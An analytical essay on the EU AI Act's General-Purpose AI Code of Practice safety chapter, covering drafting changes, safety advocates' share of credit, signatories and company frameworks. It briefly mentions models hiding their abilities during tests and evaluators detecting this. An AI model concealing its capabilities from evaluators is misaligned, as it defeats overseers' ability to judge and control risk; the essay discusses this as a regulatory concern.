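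In the final text, non-retaliation and a yearly reminder of the company's whistleblower policy are two of seven examples of a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3), so a company could follow other examples and leave out these two. The directive still applies, because Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to people who report infringements of the Act. But the third draft was clearer than the directive in covering an engineer who may see a danger that breaks no rule. The chairs seem to have shared this concern. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, they cited the limits of existing protections and asked the AI Office to open its own channel for whistleblowers, with anonymous communication.

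The changes to the safety culture provisions were more mixed. Campos found the final wording "much weaker than the initial text" and doubted that anyone could enforce it. But it is firmer than the second draft of December 2024, which only encouraged companies to promote a healthy risk culture, whereas Measure 8.3 states that they will. The measure's content is thin, because the signs of a good culture, such as staff surveys or pay that does not reward excessive risk-taking, are all optional examples.

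Changes during drafting reduced the public's access to safety information more than the regulator's. The first draft called for companies to publish their model reports, and companies objected that this was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The second draft let them remove sensitive commercial information or publish a similar document instead. The final code requires them to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks" (Measure 10.2). CSET considered this a significant limit on outside scrutiny. A researcher who doubts a company's safety claims may never see the full argument for them, although the AI Office will.

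Other removals drew less attention. The second draft contained numerical targets, such as large companies spending 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work. The drafters deleted all such targets from the third draft, explaining that several could be gamed. Deleting them was probably right, since a company can easily relabel research hours, but it left inspectors fewer figures to check. The second draft also suggested a new risk assessment each time the effective computing power used in training grew two- to fourfold. In the final text, companies choose their own trigger points for testing during development and justify them in the framework.

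The list of compulsory risks also shrank from the five in the second draft. Large-scale illegal discrimination was one of those five, but is now only one of the examples companies consider when they look for further risks. Rights groups protested, though the shorter list may suit people concerned mainly with catastrophic risks.

### The exemption for similar or safer models

A company can skip several duties for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model". Under Appendix 2, the reference model must either have gone through the full procedure or have already been on the market when the code appeared, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The company must also know the reference model well, which the code assumes if the company built it.

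The new model then qualifies on a given risk if three conditions hold. First, the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. Third, the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

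The company doesn't need external evaluators for a model that qualifies, and it doesn't need to publish a summary if the model qualifies on every risk. It can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

Campos approved of this. A company that trains a large model and two smaller ones together can put most of its effort into the large one, where the danger is greatest, and do little extra for the others. The exemption depends on not exceeding an earlier model, so it should rarely apply to a model that advances the frontier.

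The exemption is nonetheless wider than the one in the third draft. That draft exempted only models derived directly from a safe model, for instance by fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), and only if the safe model had gone through the code's procedure. The chairs warned then that an overly broad definition could "open a big loop-hole". Under the final text, the new model need not be derived from the safe one, and the safe one can be an older model that never went through the procedure. A company could therefore treat a mid-2025 model as safe mainly because nobody had yet shown otherwise. This matters most if that model was more dangerous than anyone realised, and it matters less as newer models overtake it.

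### Requirements that rise with the state of the art

Many of the chapter's duties refer to the "state of the art". A company's framework, model tests, risk modelling and risk estimates must all meet that standard. The glossary defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. It defines best practice as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best. Companies therefore cannot keep the standard low by all using the same modest methods.

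This allows requirements to rise without a new round of drafting. For example, if researchers find a better way to detect when a model is hiding its abilities during a test, and the method comes to count as state of the art, a signatory that ignores it may fall short of Measure 3.2. Campos expected the AI Office to be able to ask for a good new method within perhaps 8 to 12 months of it appearing. Previously, researchers had to persuade each company separately.

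The drawback is that companies and the regulator can disagree about where the forefront lies. The second draft offered a rough test for model evaluations, based on whether most AI safety researchers would count the method among the best. The final glossary has no such test. Companies must keep a record of why they chose a method and show it to the AI Office on request (Measure 10.1), and they must read the chapter in line with any guidance the office issues. How fast the standard rises will therefore depend a good deal on how much guidance the AI Office writes.

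The clause also does not cover safeguards, an important part of the procedure. The third draft required them to be state of the art, but Measure 5.1 now requires them to be "appropriate". Although an introductory paragraph adds that this will often mean at least the state of the art, the duty to use the latest methods is more explicit for measuring danger than for reducing it.

### Favourable and critical readings

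Campos judged the chapter a major success. Campos argued that a common list of risks should raise standards throughout the industry, because companies had been choosing which risks to test for and none was ahead of the others on every point. Written scenarios should help too, because it is hard to criticise a company's danger threshold without knowing what event it has in mind. Campos considered the rules on internal responsibility the biggest change from existing practice. In the talk, Campos was more optimistic about improving the best companies' methods than about forcing the worst to do more than the minimum.

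This reading seems too hopeful in one place. Anthropic's own policy allowed it to rely on temporary safeguards if its long-term ones were not ready when a model reached a danger threshold. Campos thought Measure 4.2 would rule this out, because it requires a company to stop if the risk is unacceptable. But the company could conclude that the temporary safeguards make the risk acceptable, so the measure does not ban the practice. The company would still have to defend that conclusion in its model report, which is an improvement on an unexplained decision.

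CSET, which had no evident part in the drafting, reached a similar overall view. It found that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices" and could meaningfully improve safety if companies adopt it widely.

The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, was more critical. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) called the code an acceptable compromise but found that the drafters had made significant concessions, particularly in the last few months. Torchio and Goodger wanted whistleblower protection restored and discrimination added to the list of risks. They thanked experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their contributions, so their criticism is not independent of the safety advocates either.

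Some of their claims do not match the final text. They wrote that the drafters had removed adequacy assessments, but Measure 1.3 still requires one at least every 12 months (the second draft required one every six). They welcomed the end of the ranking of risks, but the code still ranks the four compulsory risks above the rest. They also wrote that the code has no safeguards against systemic risk during development, but Measure 1.2 requires testing throughout a model's life and Commitment 6 protects unreleased weights.

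Torchio and Goodger have a stronger argument about timing. The AI Office need not see a full model report before the day of release, so it may learn of a new danger when the public already has the model. The second draft had at least encouraged companies to send the report two weeks earlier. Torchio and Goodger proposed requiring companies to submit interim reports before release.

The safety chapter is also weak on models that a company uses only internally. The second draft required a risk assessment before any deployment, "internally or externally". The final text requires the full procedure before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests until then. Measure 4.2 applies to a company's own use of a model, so the company may not knowingly run one whose risks it finds unacceptable. But it could use a powerful unreleased model for months, for example to write code or do research, without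 sending the AI Office a report on it. The AI Office would get advance notice mainly from reports on models already on the market, in which companies must outline their development plans for the next six months (Measure 7.3).

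## How the advocates influenced the drafting and how much credit they deserve

Safety advocates probably deserve between 5% and 30% of the credit for the protection the safety chapter offers, and 12% is a reasonable single guess. The share is fairly small because the AI Act already required companies to manage systemic risk, and because the advocates could not vote on the text or block it and had to persuade the people who could.

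Some of the best evidence will stay secret until July 2030, because everyone who chaired a working group signed a declaration not to disclose details of the drafting for five years after publication unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Outsiders can compare the drafts with what each group asked for, but a match does not prove that the request caused the change.

### The nine experts who wrote the chapter

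Nobody had more influence on the wording than the chairs and vice-chairs of the three safety groups. The biographies the European Commission published in September 2024 describe their backgrounds.

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, Oxford researcher on AI standards; Alexander Zacherl, who helped build the technical team of the UK AI Safety Institute |
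| Technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal | Daniel Privitera, founder of the KIRA Center, an AI policy nonprofit in Berlin; Nitarshan Rajkumar, Cambridge doctoral researcher and co-founder of the UK AI Safety Institute |
| Company governance | Marietje Schaake, Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament | Markus Anderljung of GovAI; Anka Reuel, Stanford doctoral researcher on technical AI governance |

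Several of the nine had worked on catastrophic risk before. Bengio chairs an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and Privitera was its lead writer. But working in a field doesn't show that someone lobbied for it. Many people on a panel of epidemiologists would also worry about pandemics. The nine also had different outlooks. Schaake is known mainly for writing about the power of technology companies over democracies, and Ziosi had worked on algorithmic bias.

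The AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise, their independence and their ability to run a large process. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) barred chairs from having any financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and required them to declare any interest related to the code. The work was unpaid.

If Anderljung or Privitera had turned the job down, the AI Office would probably have appointed someone with a similar background, because few people knew the subject well enough. So the advocates deserve little extra credit for any one appointment. The field as a whole may deserve more, since years of grants and fellowships helped create the pool the AI Office chose from. That would be a return on money spent long before the drafting, though, not on the €2.5 million estimated for the code.

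The nine had considerable freedom. The AI Office had planned to appoint a central chair to coordinate all four groups but never did, and the safety groups and the transparency and copyright group drifted apart. A co-chair who drafted the copyright rules later confirmed that the chairs adopted rules that some or even most participants rejected.

The same co-chair also said that this freedom was limited because the code needed experts to write it, companies to sign it, and the Commission and the member states to approve it. The published text therefore already stayed within what all of them would accept, while nonprofits held none of these powers.

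The experts and the advocates did know each other. In March 2025, while the drafting was under way, *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discussed how the AI Office and its British counterpart could work together. Its co-authors included Ziosi and Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute. The brief suggests that the institute would not have needed an introduction, but it is about cooperation between two public bodies, so it is not evidence that Uuk lobbied Ziosi on the code.

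### Written comments and speaking slots

The entry rules suited small expert groups. A civil society organisation had to be present in the EU and represent a wider group of people affected by the code, but academics and independent experts could join as individuals from anywhere, including Oxford or Berkeley, if they could show relevant expertise.

Most participants had little chance to speak. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that the working groups had about 300 people each and that ten preselected participants spoke at each meeting. Everyone else could answer polls, submit a question or fill in a form. If every meeting had ten speakers, the three safety groups had about 90 speaking slots across the three drafts.

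Participants submitted questions through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that the AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions, and that insiders said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for the full list of participants but never received it, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies. Safety advocates probably had less trouble finding allies, because many of them already knew each other.

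Anyone could submit written comments. The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The form asked for satisfaction scores from 1 to 5 and limited each comment box to 2,000 characters, or about 300 words, as the response from ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, shows. The second draft came out three weeks after the comments were due, so the chairs had about 17 submissions to read each day while also writing the draft. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that outside consultants would review or summarise some of the input, so the chairs may have seen some comments only in summary.

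Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even some who praised the openness of the process saw its speed and technical difficulty as barriers to entry. These conditions probably favoured groups that could propose precise replacement wording, and safety groups had people who already knew the technical material. But in their notes on the drafts, the chairs generally describe objections without naming who raised them, so it is rarely possible to trace a comment to a change in the text.

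Stakeholders could also try to influence the drafting by meeting the chairs, which left even less of a record. According to the copyright co-chair, chairs were free to meet any stakeholder who asked, but MediaLaws complains that participants were never invited to such a meeting. Both accounts can be true if only those who thought to ask could get a meeting, which would have favoured people who knew the chairs. Nobody has published a list of these meetings.

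### Research that the drafters could use

RAND's published security scale is the only work by an outside organisation that can be traced directly into the text. A drafter with a few weeks to define adequate security has good reason to adopt an existing scale. The chairs acknowledged in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had drawn on AI governance literature, industry practice and three rounds of feedback.

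RAND is not one of the five safety groups, however. Of those, SaferAI has the best claim to credit. It had published a framework that combined AI companies' practices with established risk management, and Campos thinks the code "largely improved upon" it. Both the framework and the code start from scenarios of harm and set tolerance levels in advance. But other industries have worked this way for decades, and Campos did not claim that the chairs took the approach from SaferAI.

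### Contacts with the AI Office

The AI Office shaped the text before drafting began. It wrote the consultation questions, chose the chairs and later gave them legal advice. It also supplied the proposal from which the risk assessment group was to develop its list of risks. Influencing that proposal could have achieved more than submitting dozens of comments later.

There is little evidence that safety advocates influenced the code by getting people hired at the AI Office. Some Talos alumni went to work there, as described earlier. *Current paths to impact in EU AI policy (Feb 24)* (2024), a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained how to apply and noted that people were already writing to heads of unit at the Commission to express interest. This shows an open effort to get sympathetic people hired, but not that any of them changed the code.

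The office needed help. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed its staffing problems to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all member states, and found that it had not yet hired a head for its safety unit. Officials who are short of specialists have more reason to talk to a nonprofit that employs some, though they would also have had reason to talk to the companies.

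### Public letters

The third draft, in March 2025, set off the most visible campaign. The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, joined other nonprofits and academics in writing to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. Their letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*, objected that the draft had made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and children voluntary. Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act also protested, and their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) called the narrowing of systemic risk "dangerous, undemocratic".

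The critics had more success on external evaluation than on discrimination. The final code did not restore discrimination to the compulsory list, even though some of the Act's negotiators had asked the Commission to respect their broader definition of systemic risk. According to WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group and its allies had complained of a retreat from third-party evaluation as the default. The final text makes it the default, with exceptions. A letter may have helped, although participants were pressing the same point through other channels.

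### The companies' workshops and late access

The companies had separate workshops with the chairs in every drafting round. The fourth set was in the week of 24 March 2025, according to the timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The official reason for the separate workshops, given in the Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), was that the code is addressed mainly to these companies.

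Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 US companies made up nearly half of those invited to the company workshops. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft, and Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 said organisers told participants to expect only minor changes. The Commission had promised all participants minutes of the company workshops. It maintains that they received high-level minutes, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources had not seen any. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain was less critical than most, calling the arrangement a possible compromise because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

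The copyright co-chair defended the workshops on similar grounds, arguing that Article 56 gives companies a stronger role than others, that only they can sign the code, and that they know best how their models work. These are good reasons to consult companies closely, but they do less to justify limiting everyone else to a question box.

Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, objecting that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. By headcount this is true. Just over 30 companies received invitations to the workshops, about one in twelve of the nearly 400 organisations that the AI Office approved. But being outnumbered did the companies little harm, because the chairs did not decide by counting participants.

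The companies' access seems to have grown towards the end. On 30 June 2025, ten days before the code was published, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had held bilateral meetings and had exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official and may have had good sources. Oueslati works for The Future Society, which was trying to influence the same text. The article does not name the companies.

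The Commission denies favouritism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels. He was responding to the earlier investigation, not to Nemitz and Oueslati, but his claim that everyone used the same channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's invitations to company workshops.

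The companies' main advantage was that they could refuse to sign. A code without signatures would have embarrassed the Commission, which the US government was already urging to back down. Safety advocates could make no comparable threat. A few organisations, including Reporters Without Borders, left the drafting, but others feared that leaving would only weaken the text.

A staff member at an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. Luckily for the safety advocates, much of the lobbying therefore went into the copyright chapter, which they cared little about.

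### Other organisations that claim success

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, joined all four working groups. Its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that the final text reflects most of the group's recommendations. The drafts support a weaker claim, because two provisions the group welcomes, external evaluation and incident reporting, were already in the first draft, before anyone could comment on a draft. The earlier consultation may still have helped shape them.

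Partnership on AI also credited feedback with broadening the range of risks to include fundamental rights. This claim has some merit relative to the third draft, because companies must now actively look for risks beyond the four compulsory ones. But it is wrong relative to the second draft, which still had discrimination on the compulsory list.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists, announced that the code incorporates several of its recommendations. ACM's *Impact of ETPC Recommendations on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists their themes. One was to adopt the industry's definitions of risk, and the code's compulsory risks do resemble those in companies' own frameworks. But the companies wanted that too, so the ACM may have made no difference. Another was to extend the code beyond foundation models, the large models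 on which other products build. The code was not extended, and the chairs could hardly have extended it, because the Act limits it to general-purpose models.

ALLAI, a Dutch nonprofit, makes a similar claim. Its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the group as an active contributor to the safety chapter and says that its expert Catelijne Muller presented to the working groups several times. That is good evidence of access. But if every organisation took credit for each provision it had supported, the shares of credit would add up to far more than 100%. The safety advocates' own claims should be discounted for the same reason.

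### A provision that survived and one that disappeared

The advocates were most successful on external evaluation. The chairs included it in the first draft, weakened it in the second and made it the default again by July. In between, the Future of Life Institute argued for testing by qualified third parties, as its entry in the German lobbying register shows. Rights groups and Partnership on AI also wanted external evaluation.

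The idea therefore had many supporters, and the chairs had written it down before the dispute began. If the safety advocates supplied a third of the outside pressure, and that pressure accounted for half the difference between a weak rule and the final one, they were responsible for about 17% of the difference, though both fractions are guesses. The German entry, dated 30 June, probably came too late to matter much.

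The drafters reduced whistleblower protection to an optional example some time between March and July 2025. Ordinary participants had no new draft to comment on during those months, but some US companies did, if Nemitz and Oueslati are right.

No published evidence shows that the companies had the whistleblower provision deleted. The Commission's lawyers may have thought that the EU's whistleblower directive made it unnecessary. Whoever was responsible, the advocates could not prevent the deletion. They had the most influence in late 2024, when the chairs were looking for ideas, and the least in the final months, when the companies and the Commission were deciding what they could accept.

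### The case for a small share

Any competent drafters would have turned the four duties of Article 55 into some procedure for managing risk. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs said they were guided mainly by the Act.

Much of that procedure existed already. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, published by AI Frontiers, compares the framework that companies must write with the safety policies that many of them had published, and the letter to Virkkunen cites such documents from nine companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft's safety measures with what leading companies had voluntarily promised or done. Campos co-wrote that paper, so it is not an attempt by critics to belittle the code.

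The Commission, not the advocates, selected the chairs. If no safety nonprofit had taken part, Bengio and the other eight would still have written the chapter and would probably have cared about the same dangers.

### The case for a large share

CSET judged that the chapter goes far beyond current practice, and companies can abandon their existing voluntary policies whenever they like. Companies also had outside help developing those policies, including from GovAI, which had advised several of them. Without the safety groups, most outside comments on the chapter would have come from companies that wanted fewer duties and from rights groups with different priorities. The chairs might then have found it harder to justify a demanding text, whatever they personally believed.

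The shortage of specialists also helped the advocates. Chairs who were working unpaid and to a deadline had reason to rely on the few outsiders who could explain how a model might hide its abilities during a test, or how much access an evaluator needs to detect this.

The advocates had also worked on the Act itself. The Future of Life Institute opened its Brussels office in mid-2021 with a team of three. NEWS.am, summarising a late-2022 Politico report, described the institute as an effective lobbyist that had influenced some of the most contested parts of the law, at times against Google and Microsoft. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a conservative member of the Parliament, praised its legal and technical expertise. These accounts date from a year before negotiators agreed on Article 55, so they show that the institute was a capable lobbyist but not that it influenced that article.

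If the advocates are credited for Article 55, the cost of their work on it should be counted too. The Future of Life Institute alone would have spent about €1 million, assuming three people for two and a half years at €137,000 per person per year. Including that would raise the central cost estimate from €2.5 million to €3.5 million, before adding any other group.

### An estimate of the credit share

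The estimate multiplies two assumed shares. The first is the share of the chapter's protective value that, when the drafting began, neither Article 55 nor the companies' own practice would have secured. The second is the share of that remaining value that the advocates brought about.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value still open | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Part due to the advocates | 15% | 30% | 60% |
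| Credit share | 4.5% | 12% | 30% |

In the low case, the safety groups were one voice among many, and the chairs they spoke to already agreed with them. In the high case, the chairs could not have written or defended the demanding parts without the groups. The high case is hard to believe unless the groups also get some credit for training the experts or for earlier work on the Act, and the cost of that work must then be counted too. The evidence on individual provisions better fits an estimate in the middle, but 8% or 20% would be about as defensible as 12%.

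The choice makes a large difference. The next table shows how much the safety chapter would have to be worth for the advocates to recover their €2.5 million. The first column of values assumes that every company follows the chapter in full and would not have acted without it. The second uses the illustration from the start, in which a quarter of the companies change their behaviour.

| Credit share | If all companies change | If a quarter do |
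|---|---|---|
| 5% | €50 million | €200 million |
| 12% | €21 million | €83 million |
| 30% | €8 million | €33 million |

These thresholds are low if the chapter does anything to prevent catastrophes. Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic would cost €1 trillion. With 5% of the credit and full compliance, the advocates break even if the chapter cuts the chance of such a pandemic by 1 in 20,000. With 30% of the credit, a cut of 1 in 120,000 is enough. Nobody can measure changes that small, so the calculation cannot settle whether the work was worth the money. It does show that a low share of the credit would not by itself make the investment a bad one, whereas companies ignoring the code would.

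### Resentment among rights groups

The compulsory list of risks caused the worst conflict between the camps. In confidential papers to member states, Google and Microsoft asked for large-scale illegal discrimination to be removed from the list, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they used identical wording. The third draft moved discrimination to the optional risks. Van der Geest complained that companies would now decide for themselves which harms to rights were foreseeable.

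The chairs gave three reasons for the change, according to their critics' summary. They argued that companies could comply more easily if the code resembled the frameworks they already used, and that harm to rights tends to come more from the products built on a model than from the model itself. They also read the Act as requiring a systemic risk to arise from the abilities of the most advanced models.

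The signatories of the letter CDT published rejected all three. They argued that most companies' frameworks hardly mention rights, so copying them repeats the gap; that bias can enter while a company trains a model, before anyone builds a product on it; and that the Act's definition of systemic risk explicitly includes effects on fundamental rights. The Act's wording supports the last point, and some of the negotiators who had agreed on that wording backed the critics. The chairs' reading also had a basis, because the same definition refers to risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

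The available evidence suggests that the companies, rather than the safety advocates, caused the downgrade. Pour Demain and The Future Society signed the letter against it. The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and GovAI did not, though there are many ordinary reasons for not signing a letter. Still, the outcome suited people whose main concern is catastrophe, because assessing the risks they worry about stayed compulsory. Since the chairs were known for work on AI safety, a rights group could easily suspect a trade.

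The suspicion hurts safety groups even if it is wrong, because rights groups have more members, older ties to the Parliament and a say in how the rules develop. The two camps agree on outside evaluation, publication and whistleblowers, which are among the final code's weakest points. Safety groups that want stronger provisions on these in the next version will need the support of the rights groups that lost out in this one. The joint letter probably helped to limit the damage, and it required very little of two small organisations.

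### The dispute over effective altruism

In March 2026 the argument turned to the officials who enforce the code. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that many people in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's focus on catastrophe has growing influence there. Effective altruism tries to find out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its followers regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers, and several funders of AI safety, including Coefficient Giving, have ties to the movement. Bertuzzi contrasted effective altruism with a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights.

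The links are plausible, since the 2024 guide to jobs at the AI Office appeared on the movement's forum and Talos has trained people for such posts. But "links" can mean anything from a career funded by the movement to a conference attended as a student. They may also have an innocent explanation, because when an employer pays much less than technology companies and recruits slowly, the specialists who still apply will often be those who believe the work is important.

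The Commission does not seem to have answered the report publicly. The closest it came was Virkkunen's reply to a Polish member of the Parliament who had asked about technical capacity. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the safety unit has more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This information bears on their competence but does not address what they believe or who paid for their training.

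The criticism isn't new either. Politico raised the Future of Life Institute's ties to effective altruism in 2022, and the EU still agreed on strict rules for the most advanced models a year later. The criticism may do more harm now, because the AI Office has moved from writing rules to applying them. A company under investigation can present the investigation as a movement's project, and rights groups that feel pushed aside have little reason to dispute that.

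The advisory bodies around the AI Office look more balanced than the dispute would suggest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, chairs the office's scientific panel, and Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, is vice-chair. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the separate stakeholder forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European branch as one of its two co-chairs in November 2026. This gives rights groups a formal way to press for broader enforcement, and safety advocates will have to work with them in the forum.

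## What companies and the AI Office have done under the code

The code has changed some of the documents that companies write, but there is much less evidence that it has changed how they build, test or release models. Nearly all the leading Western developers signed it, and at least two have since published frameworks that cover its four compulsory risks. The AI Office has sent formal questions to providers since August 2026, but by 6 December the Commission had announced no fines or formal investigations under these rules.

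### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. Some early signatories had evidently left the list, but Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were still on it.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
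| Signed everything, and probably have models with systemic risk | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed everything, mostly with smaller or specialised models | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
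| Absent | All the leading Chinese developers |

The split between the first two rows is an estimate. If it is about right, the safety chapter matters for seven signatories, and the other 15 gave up little by accepting it.

Meta had complained that the code set Europe "down the wrong path", according to TechInformed, while xAI accused the chapters it rejected of "overreach". It is a little surprising that xAI, a reluctant signatory, accepted the safety chapter but rejected those on copyright and transparency. xAI may have thought the safety chapter would require little of it. It published its safety framework on 20 August 2025, within weeks of signing. Measure 4.1 of the code requires measurable risk tiers, but the final version of the framework left out specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft.

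Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. Nonprofits cannot sign the code, so safety advocates probably have no seat on it. That matters because many of the chapter's duties depend on what counts as the state of the art, and the taskforce is an obvious place to discuss that.

### What company frameworks looked like at the start

The most detailed picture of what companies had promised comes from SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a weight and a score from 0 to 100%, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases such as "may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying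 risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best written provision from any of the 12 companies on each criterion.

The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best provisions would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail anything close to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The code's suggested division of responsibilities includes both functions. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, which the code requires. If the code works, later versions of the companies' frameworks should improve on these points first.

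The study cannot show whether that has begun to happen. Several of the frameworks it graded predated the code. Anthropic's dated from May 2025 and OpenAI's from April, according to the comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). SaferAI's previous assessment, in 2024, covered everything companies published, including research papers, so the two sets of scores cannot be read as a trend.

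Stelling and colleagues also describe the criteria as aspirational and merely similar to some of the code's provisions, so a score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic met 34% of its commitments. They graded only public frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. The AI Office receives a signatory's unredacted framework, which could be much more detailed than anything SaferAI saw.

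Grouping the same scores by who signed the safety chapter suggests that a signature said little about the quality of a company's framework.

| Signed the safety chapter | Score | Did not sign | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | G42 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 33% | Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | NVIDIA | 16% |
| Amazon | 18% | Magic | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Naver | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | | |
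| Cohere | 8% | | |
| Median | 18% | Median | 16% |

Meta, which refused to sign, scored slightly higher than Google. With only 12 companies, a two-point difference between the medians is not meaningful. G42's third place also calls for some caution because, as the study discloses, SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

Mistral, a French company, is missing from the table. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, it promised to publish a framework, but it had not done so when SaferAI made its assessment. As a signatory of the code, it has to write one for any model with systemic risk. The code may therefore have changed Mistral more than Anthropic or OpenAI, but outsiders might never see the change because the code requires companies to publish so little.

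### New frameworks and old practices

The clearest response to the code is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May 2026. It is the public summary of the safety framework that the code requires. It is also OpenAI's framework under a Californian law on advanced AI, so it is harder to tell whether the code or the law led to a given promise.

Much of the content is not new. The tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons cover dangers that OpenAI already tracked, and the company said in its announcement that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages serious risks. On 31 July, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) presented pre-release testing, published model reports and outside testers as things the company had done "for years". That statement revised neither framework and mostly described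 existing practice as compliance.

A few things do look new, or at least newly written down:

- OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.
- It will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.
- The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.
- It will assess the framework at least once a year and draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the code.

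Manipulation is the most useful of these for tracing the code's influence, because it is one of the code's four compulsory risks but California's law leaves it out of its definition of catastrophic risk. The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, whereas its separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers all four of the code's risks, according to Anthropic's list of its voluntary commitments. Anthropic published the framework in December 2025 to comply with the Californian law, but the code is the likelier reason it covers manipulation.

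Google DeepMind was the only company in SaferAI's study to cover all four areas. Its framework dated from September 2025, ten weeks after the code. The timing is consistent with the code having influenced the framework, though Google may have planned the change anyway.

The code requires measurable risk tiers for manipulation, as it does for other risks, but OpenAI's public document gives none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence campaigns than testing before release. That may be right, since the same persuasive text can be harmless or part of a campaign depending on who sends it and how often.

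The other obvious gap is in outside testing, the provision on which safety advocates probably had the most influence. The code makes outside testing the default, but OpenAI's public wording is that it "may solicit" input from external experts, who may include independent evaluators. This leaves the company free to do without outside testers, although it does use them, and the unredacted version sent to the AI Office could be firmer.

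Both companies now keep two sets of documents, one for their own policy and one for regulators. SaferAI chose to grade Anthropic's voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive than the compliance framework. Keeping two sets could be harmless if the legal document sets a minimum and the voluntary one goes further, but it also makes it easier for the two to diverge. The first draft of the code tried to prevent this problem for model reports.

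### Checking Campos's forecast

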